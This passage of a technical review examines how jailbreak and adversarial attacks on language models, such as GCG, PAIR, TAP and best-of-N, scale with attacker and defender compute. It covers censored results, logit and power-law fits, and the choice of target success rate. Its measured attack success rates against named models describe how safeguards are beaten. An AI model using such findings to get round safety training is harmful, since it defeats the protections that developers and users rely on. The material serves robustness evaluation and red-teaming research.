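PAIR writes one new prompt for each target call, so it probably averaged about seven prompt-writing calls and seven target calls, or 14 in total. ReNeLLM used about 18. The totals are similar, but PAIR sent about seven times as many suspicious messages to the target. PAIR would suit an attacker with limited computing power, while ReNeLLM would suit one who expects the company running the target to suspend their account.

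Counting target calls and attacker calls separately can still leave out some of the work in an attack. ReNeLLM uses another model to check that each rewritten prompt is still harmful, and He and colleagues count those checks as neither target calls nor attacker calls. Their counting method also excludes the length of each reply, API prices and the labour of writing templates, and it doesn't yet cover attacks over several turns of conversation.

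### Targets that the attack never reaches

When an attack reaches its cap without succeeding, the effort needed for success is censored, and studies record it in different ways. Howe and colleagues' procedure for finding the effort needed for a 2% success rate returns "None" if the attack never reaches that rate, which leaves no point to plot. Ehghaghi and colleagues record infinity. When averaging target calls, He and colleagues record the cap itself.

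These conventions can give very different averages. Against gpt-oss-120b, best-of-N succeeded on 71% of requests and used an average of 60.9 target calls. The failures contributed 100 calls each, or 29 calls to the average. Leaving them out gives an average of about 45 calls per successful request. Counting each failure as infinite makes the average infinite, although the median stays finite because more than half the requests succeeded. The 60.9 average would rise with a higher cap, because the failed requests would use more calls.

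Dropping failed attacks causes more error when researchers fit a slope, because attacks fail most often where the defence is strongest. In this invented example, the attack can run for up to 128 iterations, and each level of defence has one easy input and one hard one.

| Defence effort | True cost, easy input | True cost, hard input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 32 |
| 4 | 16 | 256, never reached |
| 16 | 128 | 2,048, never reached |

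On logarithmic axes, a line fitted to the true attack effort for all six inputs has a slope of 1.5, which favours the defender. Dropping the two inputs that the attack did not break within the cap lowers the slope to 0.95, which slightly favours the attacker. Recording their effort as 128 instead gives a slope of exactly 1. The cap creates the attacker's apparent advantage, and a higher cap would remove it.

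A censored regression avoids this by treating 128 as a lower bound on the effort required for each unreached input. It fits a line that gives high probability to the exact effort values and to the remaining values being above 128. It still requires enough exact values and an assumption about how effort scatters around the line.

For success rates, researchers can borrow a method from medical trials, where some patients leave before the outcome is known. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents that assist with illegal tasks, counts how many attack strategies it takes to get the first harmful result. It estimates the share of tasks still unbroken after s strategies as

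(1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₛ/nₛ),

where nₖ is the number of tasks still under test at strategy k and dₖ is the number that strategy k breaks. Suppose the first strategy breaks 40 of 100 tasks, the evaluator runs out of money for 20 of the other 60, and the second strategy breaks 10 of the remaining 40. The estimate is 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% unbroken, so 55% broken. Counting the 20 abandoned tasks as failures would give 50%, and dropping them would give 62.5%.

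This works only if the reason for stopping is unrelated to how close a task was to breaking. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025), which estimates how many replies a model gives before an unsafe one, designs its caps to meet a version of this condition. An evaluator who gives up early on tasks that look hopeless would violate it and overestimate the attack's success.

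A censored result can also look more final than it is. *Snare* (2026) proposes a defence that uses trap tokens against attacks like GCG, and tests it against an attacker who knows the tokens. The attack never succeeded, even after 4,000 steps, and *Snare* concludes that extra steps use more compute without making the attack more effective. But the average loss fell from 1.190 at 1,000 steps to 1.070 at 2,000 and 0.952 at 4,000, so each doubling lowered it by about 0.12, with no sign of levelling off. The test shows that success takes more than 4,000 steps, but not whether 50,000 would be enough.

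### Changing the cap in Canale's reanalysis

The cap also affects measurements of defence effort, because a developer has to decide how strong an attack the model must withstand. Canale repeated the Spam analysis with weaker evaluation attacks and with different target success rates. The last column shows the growth in defence compute from the smallest model to the largest that each exponent implies.

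| Evaluation attack | Target success rate | Exponent | Growth in defence compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 iterations | 10% | 0.60 | 33-fold |
| 64 iterations | 10% | 0.50 | 18-fold |
| 32 iterations | 10% | 0.50 | 18-fold |
| 128 iterations | 5% | 0.58 | 30-fold |
| 128 iterations | 20% | 0.47 | 16-fold |

All five exponents are below 1, but growth varies by a factor of about two. A safety budget that grows as N^0.5 appears to just keep pace under the weaker attacks but to fall behind in the main analysis. The 95% interval for the main estimate includes all the others, so the data don't establish that a stronger attack raises the exponent.

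Canale also warns that a fixed attacker may find a smaller share of a model's failures as the model gets stronger, which would make the exponent too low. The proposed check is to repeat the test with an attacker that grows with the target, for example by scaling attack compute in proportion to the compute needed to run the target. Fixing the number of GCG iterations already does this. With a fixed number of FLOP, the largest models would instead face the weakest attacks.

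None of the models trained against the weak RandomToken attack reached a target, so the training compute needed is censored in every case, and dropping the unreached targets would leave no data. Substituting each model's total training compute would produce an exponent, but it would mostly reflect how long Howe and colleagues chose to train each model size. Canale was therefore right to report no exponent for these models.

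### A defence curve against a frozen attack

Some studies vary only the defence. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, an early example from image recognition, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. They varied model size, the strength of the attack used in training and the amount of data, among other things. They tested every model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and measured robust accuracy, the share of pictures a model still classified correctly.

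Taking the best model at each level of training compute, they fitted

robust accuracy = C × FLOP^0.01.

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much compute raises robust accuracy from 60% to only 61.4%, and reaching 70% would take about 5 million times as much. The second figure is very sensitive to rounding. The unrounded exponent could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, which would put the required increase anywhere from 24 trillion times down to about 29,000 times.

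Differences in implementation also outweighed large differences in compute. Debenedetti and colleagues got 59.92% with a published recipe that had originally given 63.58%. By their formula, closing that gap would take nearly 400 times as much compute.

The curve supports their conclusion that more compute alone was an inefficient way to make these classifiers robust. It can't show whether attackers or defenders gain as both increase their effort, because the attack stays the same. Suppose ten times as much defence compute raises robust accuracy from 60% to 61.4%. An attacker might then need twice the effort to restore the old success rate, or 100 times, and the defence curve would be the same. The slope of the equal-success curve would be 0.3 in the first case, which favours the attacker, and 2 in the second, which favours the defender.

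The limit on AutoAttack is also different because it restricts how far the attacker may change each pixel rather than how long they may search. A search that already finds nearly every weakness within that limit gains little from more steps, so attack success might stay flat even in an experiment that varied attack compute. The attacks on language models discussed here have no comparable natural limit.

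A frozen attack may also be poorly suited to the defence being tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that attacks adapted to a particular defence defeat many reported defences.

### What a full report contains

The most useful result is the full curve of attack success against budget. For attacks that make independent tries, researchers can calculate it from one large sample. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) generated G = 10,000 variants of each request and counted the number H that worked. The chance that N randomly chosen variants all fail is the number of ways to choose N from the G − H failures, divided by the number of ways to choose N from all G. Averaging this chance over the requests gives the share still unbroken at each budget up to G. A request with no successes counts as unbroken at all of these budgets.

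At the large-budget end of such a curve, the hardest request in the test set accounts for almost all of the remaining failures, which makes the curve bend. *Escaping Alignment* shows that this bend can look like a real change in how the attack scales, and that it moves to larger budgets when the test set contains more requests. A report should therefore give the number of requests. The calculation doesn't apply to attacks such as TAP, where each call builds on earlier replies. For these attacks, researchers have to record the call at which each request first succeeded.

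Studies should report their stopping rule because it affects how much the judge's errors inflate the measured success rate. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successful attacks, and a run stops at the first reply counted as a success. If the errors were independent, a model that never complied would appear to fail on 1% of requests after one attempt and on 63% after 100. Rechecking the replies counted as successes with a different judge would catch many of these errors.

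For each target the attack never reached, the report should give the largest budget tried and why the run ended there. A search that used all its iterations might have succeeded with more, whereas a higher cap would not have helped an attack that had already tried all eight of its templates.

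## Raw success rates, logits and the choice of target rate

On a plot of raw attack success rate (ASR) against budget, a rise from 1% to 2% looks the same as a rise from 50% to 51%, but the first roughly doubles the odds of success and the second raises them by only 4%. Howe and colleagues therefore plot the logit (log-odds) of the ASR in most of their figures on attack compute.

### The logit line

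On those axes their results lie close to straight lines, a pattern that Gleave called a "log logit relationship". Let ρ be the ASR and κ the attack compute. A straight line with slope a and intercept b means

log₁₀(ρ/(1 − ρ)) = a × log₁₀ κ + b.

Raising ten to the power of each side gives ρ/(1 − ρ) = 10ᵇκᵃ, so the odds of success follow a power law in compute. Solving for the rate gives

ρ = 10ᵇκᵃ / (1 + 10ᵇκᵃ).

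When success is rare, 10ᵇκᵃ is far below 1, so ρ = 10ᵇκᵃ/(1 + 10ᵇκᵃ) ≈ 10ᵇκᵃ and the success rate grows roughly as κᵃ. When success is common, the failure rate is 1 − ρ = 1/(1 + 10ᵇκᵃ) ≈ 10⁻ᵇκ⁻ᵃ, which shrinks roughly as κ⁻ᵃ. With a = 0.5, each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by ten, so four such increases take an attack from a 1% success rate to about 9%, 50%, 91% and then 99%.

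The line has the same exponent at both ends, but a real attack may not. If an attack improves quickly at first and then stalls on a few difficult inputs, its curve will bend.

The slope also reflects how much the inputs vary in difficulty. If each input has a breaking point, the compute at which the attack first succeeds on it, then the ASR at κ is the share of inputs whose breaking points lie below κ. A straight logit line means that the logarithms of the breaking points follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. The shallower the slope, the wider the spread of breaking points. With a = 1, the input at the 90th percentile takes 81 times as much compute to break as the input at the 10th, and with a = 0.5 it takes 6,561 times as much. Howe and colleagues don't explain why breaking points should follow this distribution, so for GCG the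 logit line is only an empirical fit.

### What a change of scale can alter

Any rescaling that preserves order, such as the logit, keeps every observed curve crossing. If one attack has a higher success rate than another at 5 calls but a lower one at 100, as He and colleagues found when comparing TAP and best-of-N, the same is true of its logits. Rescaling the vertical axis also preserves horizontal distances. If one model takes eight times as much compute as another to reach a 20% success rate, it still does after the rescaling.

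Rescaling success rates can change which curve is steeper and where extended lines meet. Suppose ten times the compute raises an attack's success rate from 2% to 10% against model A, and from 40% to 60% against model B. The table compares four scales. On each scale, a straight line passes through each model's two points and continues to larger budgets.

| Vertical scale | Change for A | Change for B | Steeper line | Where the lines meet |
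|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | Up 8 points | Up 20 points | B | Never |
| Logarithm of the rate | Rate rises 5-fold | Rate rises 1.5-fold | A | Only above 100% |
| Logit | Odds rise 5.4-fold | Odds rise 2.25-fold | A | 3.9 decades after the first measurement, near 94% |
| log(−log ASR) | −log ASR falls 41% | −log ASR falls 44% | B | Never |

A decade is a tenfold increase in compute. At four decades, the raw lines predict 34% for A and an impossible 120% for B. The logit lines predict about 95% for both, and the lines on the last scale predict 63% and 92%. The lines fit the measurements perfectly on all four scales, because any two points lie on a line, so the predicted crossing results from the choice of scale.

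Raw success rates and logits agree about which of two curves is steeper when both curves are at the same success rate, because converting to logits then stretches both equally. They can disagree when the curves are compared at the same budget, because the success rates may differ. Howe and colleagues report that logit slopes generally fall as Pythia models grow on Spam and IMDB, and Gleave describes this as the attacker having to spend more for "a fixed increase", which here means an increase in logits. If an attack already succeeds 95% of the time on a small model with a slope of 0.8, and 50% of the time on a large model with a slope of 0.4, ten times the compute adds 4 percentage points against the small model and 22 against the large one. If both rates are below 50% and the larger model has the lower one, a shallower logit slope also means a smaller gain in percentage points.

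The pattern doesn't hold for every attack. The slopes rise with model size for RandomToken on WordLength and for BEAST on Spam. Howe and colleagues warn that the fits for one set of Qwen2.5 results "can be deceiving", because larger models appear to resist extra compute better while the fitted trend indicates the opposite.

### Where the best-of-N power law comes from

The last scale in the table comes from Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They sent models up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 159 harmful requests and found that success after N attempts roughly followed

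−log(ASR) = c × N⁻ᵠ,

where c and q are constants. Taking logarithms again gives a straight line with slope −q. To fit it, they simulated 100 reorderings of the recorded attempts, averaged the success rates, dropped the first five points and used ordinary linear regression. The slope was similar for many models, while the height of the line varied a lot. Parallel lines never cross, so on this scale most models would keep their ranking at any budget.

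Lines fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. They consistently underestimated success for the models that ended up most vulnerable.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the power law. If each attempt on a request succeeds with chance p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls exponentially with N. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is about 0.003% for a request with p = 10% and about 90% for one with p = 0.1%. The average failure rate at large N therefore depends almost entirely on the hardest requests.

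Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average follows a power law with exponent q if the share of requests with a success chance below p shrinks as p^q near zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. With q = 0.5, requests with a chance below 1 in 10,000 are a tenth as common as those with a chance below 1 in 100. The result also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the data of Hughes and colleagues, with attack success rising faster than a power law. Attacks succeeded on every request within the budget, so the model had no tail of very hard requests.

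The exponent q therefore depends on the set of requests as much as on the model. A test set with more requests that are almost impossible to jailbreak gives a smaller q, even if the model and the attack stay the same.

### The Beta model

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this explanation into a forecasting method called SABER. The method models each request's chance of success, θ, as a draw from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1). When α is small, many requests have a chance of success close to zero.

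The chance that N attempts on one request all fail is (1 − θ)ᴺ. Multiplying this by the density only raises the power of (1 − θ) by N, so the average over all requests has an exact form:

1 − ASR = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)].

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large N the second ratio approaches N^−α, so failure falls as

1 − ASR ≈ C × N^−α, with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β).

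If every chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely, α and β are both 1 and the exact formula gives 1/(N + 1). *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that any distribution that follows a power law near zero, not just the Beta distribution, leads to power-law scaling in N.

A larger α means that risk grows faster with N. Feng and colleagues write the opposite at one point, but their formula clearly implies this reading. With a fitted α of 0.16, ten times as many attempts remove 31% of the remaining failures, and with a fitted α of 0.99, they remove 90%.

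To forecast the failure rate after N attempts, Feng and colleagues try each request n times, estimate α from the counts of successes, and multiply the failure rate after n attempts by (n/N)^α. They tested this method, SABER, on 159 requests with all twelve combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. Its forecasts for 1,000 attempts from 100 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The paper gives this error as 1.25 and 1.8 elsewhere, but 1.66 is the average of the twelve errors in its results table. SABER's largest error was a 6-point underestimate. A simpler method, which takes each request's observed success rate as its true chance, was off by 12.04 points. It treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable.

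The fits also show why the ranking of two attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes beat random text changes on the first attempt, but random changes had the higher success rate after 15 attempts. The fitted α was 0.16 for the suffixes and 0.37 for the random changes. With the fitted values of β, the exact formula correctly predicts that the ranking reverses, but its estimate of about nine attempts for the crossing is only roughly right.

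Nine of the twelve combinations passed a statistical test of whether the Beta distribution fitted. One was marginal and two failed, partly because too many requests had success rates near 0% or 100%. A pass means only that the test found no clear mismatch with 159 requests.

The test provides little information about the hardest requests, which matter most for long forecasts. If 10,000 attempts on a request all fail, the chance of success per attempt could still be anywhere from zero to about 0.03%. Feng and colleagues show that if a share π of requests can never be broken, the ASR levels off at 1 − π. The Beta model without an unbreakable share, the power law of Hughes and colleagues and the logit line all approach 100%. Hughes and colleagues suggest that best-of-N may eventually jailbreak any request, but a formula that always approaches 100% can't be evidence for this.

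*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) shows how much the assumed tail can affect forecasts. It used small evaluations to forecast how often models would produce specific harmful outputs in a much larger set of queries. When it assumed a log-normal tail, moderate errors about the most dangerous queries led to extreme underestimates of how often such queries would occur. A Gumbel tail, another standard shape for extreme values, did much better.

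### How straight a logit line should be

If the Beta model is right, a logit line is straight only when α = 1, where the odds of success are exactly N/β. For other values of α, the slope is close to 1 while success is rare, because doubling the attempts doubles the ASR, and it approaches α at large N. Most of the fitted values of α are below 1, so most of the lines should flatten.

The table applies the exact formula to random text changes against Llama 3.1 8B, for which one judge's results gave α = 0.54 and β = 16.16.

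| Attempts | ASR | Logit slope | Slope of log(−log ASR), sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 3% to 23% | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| 10 to 100 | 23% to 66% | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 66% to 89% | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 89% to 97% | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Success rates plotted on the scale of Hughes and colleagues follow a nearly straight line from ten attempts on, but on the logit scale the line still curves until about 1,000 attempts. A straight line on the logit scale through the results at 1 and 10 attempts would reach 99% success at about 4,300 attempts, whereas the model that produced those results reaches that rate at about 80,000.

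Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give further reasons to distrust straight-line fits. Success rates at different N come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are more precise than others. Ordinary regression ignores both problems. The failure rate can also be the sum of two power laws, a large one that shrinks quickly and a small one that shrinks slowly. Suppose the failure rate after N attempts is 0.8/N + 0.1/N^0.2. A straight line through the results at 1 and 10 attempts on logarithmic axes predicts a failure rate of 0.4% at 1,000 attempts, but the true rate is 2.6%.

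All of these derivations assume independent attempts. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attacks that learn from earlier failures, such as PAIR. The theory also doesn't cover GCG, because each string builds on the one before, but it does cover RandomToken, which starts afresh with every draw. If α is below 1 and equal for all models, the bend would make the line for a more robust model steeper over the same range of attempts. So if larger classifiers start lower on Spam and IMDB, the bend can't explain why their RandomToken lines are shallower. Under the Beta model, a smaller α for larger classifiers would explain the shallower lines, and would mean that these classifiers have relatively more inputs that are very hard to attack.

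### Choosing the target rate

An equal-success curve avoids the choice of vertical scale because it shows only the effort at which the ASR reaches a fixed target, but researchers still have to choose that target. On a logit line with slope a, raising the target from 2% to 50% multiplies the odds by 49 and the attack effort by 49^(1/a).

| Logit slope a | Effort for 50%, relative to 2% |
|---|---|
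| 2 | 7 times |
| 1 | 49 times |
| 0.5 | 2,401 times |
| 0.25 | 5.8 million times |

If the attack needs a hundredth of the defender's compute to reach a 2% success rate and the slope is 0.5, it needs 24 times the defender's compute to reach 50%. Changing the target rate therefore moves the level crossover, even though the model and the attack stay the same.

The target rate can also change which of two models looks harder to attack. Suppose the attack reaches 2% after 100 units of effort on model X, with a slope of 0.5, and after 1,000 units on model Y, with a slope of 1. Reaching 50% then takes about 240,000 units on X and 49,000 on Y. The two success curves cross at 17%, so Y looks harder to attack at targets below 17%, and X does at targets above it. Experiments would have to measure both curves that far to confirm the crossing. If they stopped at 5%, it would be an extrapolation.

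The finding that attack outpaces defence could also depend on the target success rate. If adversarial training shifts a model's logit line sideways without tilting it, the equal-success curves for 2% and 50% are parallel. But if a tenfold increase in defence also lowers the logit slope from 0.5 to 0.4, the factor by which the required attack effort grows is seven times as large for 50% as for 2%. An equal-success curve with a slope of 0.5 at the 2% target, which favours the attacker, would then have a slope of about 1.35 at the 50% target, which favours the defender. Howe and colleagues draw these curves only for 2%, so they don't show whether the result holds at other targets.

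In Canale's reanalysis, the exponent for defence compute stayed well below 1 at target rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, which gives some reassurance about moderate changes in the target rate. But that exponent describes how defence compute grows with model size, not how attack effort grows with defence effort.

A target of 50% causes problems when many results lie close to it. Ehghaghi and colleagues note that users can adjust their 50% target for each case. Against two versions of Tulu 3, GCG succeeded on 52% and 54% of requests within ten queries, so the compute needed to reach the target was 521 and 504 TFLOP. With a target of 55%, both figures would be infinite. PAIR reached 42% against the version with supervised fine-tuning only, so its compute figure is infinite at 50% but would be finite at 40%. Templates averaged 50% against that version over ten runs, with some variation, so several runs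 probably ended below the target. The reported average of 52 TFLOP is finite, so it presumably leaves those runs out or comes from a pooled curve.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also report a measure based on the area under the whole risk-compute curve. It needs no target rate and is finite for every model, but it depends on where the experiment stops.

The right target rate depends on what the attacker wants. A low target suits a spammer who needs any message to get through, because they can try many inputs briefly and give up on those that don't work quickly. If reaching the 2% point takes one unit of effort and the slope is 0.5, each success takes 50 units when every attack stops there and about 4,800 units when every attack runs to the 50% point. A target of 50% or more is closer to the problem of someone who needs the answer to one particular question and can't switch to an easier one.

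### Measuring a 2% success rate

Howe and colleagues test each saved model on 500 inputs, so a measured rate of 2% is ten successes. The 95% interval for the true rate is about 1.1% to 3.6%. The next table converts such intervals into uncertainty about attack effort, assuming a logit slope of 0.5.

| Target | Successes in 500 | 95% interval for the rate | True effort, relative to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
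| 2% | 10 | 1.1% to 3.6% | 0.3 to 3.4 times |
| 10% | 50 | 7.7% to 12.9% | 0.6 to 1.8 times |
| 50% | 250 | 45.6% to 54.4% | 0.7 to 1.4 times |

There can be fewer than 500 usable inputs, because the ASR counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. The smallest Qwen2.5 classifier gets about 67% right on Harmless, which would leave about 334 inputs, and 2% of those is fewer than seven.

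The way Howe and colleagues interpolate adds another error. They draw a straight line between the first two neighbouring iterations on either side of the target. With rates of r₁ after iteration i − 1 and r₂ after iteration i, the estimate for a target t is

(i − 1) + (t − r₁)/(r₂ − r₁).

Whether this line is straight in raw rates or in logits hardly matters between two late iterations, but it matters a great deal within the first. If the ASR jumps from 0% to 8% after one iteration, the formula puts the 2% point at a quarter of an iteration, while a logit line with a slope of 0.5 puts it at about a twentieth. Nobody can run a fraction of an iteration, so the attacker's minimum effort is one. The gap between a quarter and one is large on a logarithmic axis. It affects models with little adversarial training most, which lowers the left end of the equal-success curve and makes the curve look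 steeper.

The rule also accepts the first crossing, even if the rate then drops below the target again. With only ten successes needed, one or two chance successes can trigger it early. Canale's check at the next checkpoint guards against the same problem on the defence side, though dropping it changed the Spam exponent only from 0.60 to 0.61.

A higher target rate would reduce the sampling error but require a longer attack. With a slope of 0.5, reaching 10% takes about 30 times as much effort as reaching 2%. If an attack succeeds on 2% of inputs after ten iterations, it needs about 300 iterations to reach 10% and 24,000 to reach 50%, but the evaluations stop at 128. Testing 5,000 inputs at the 2% target would take ten times the computing instead of thirty, and would narrow the interval to between about 1.6% and 2.4%.
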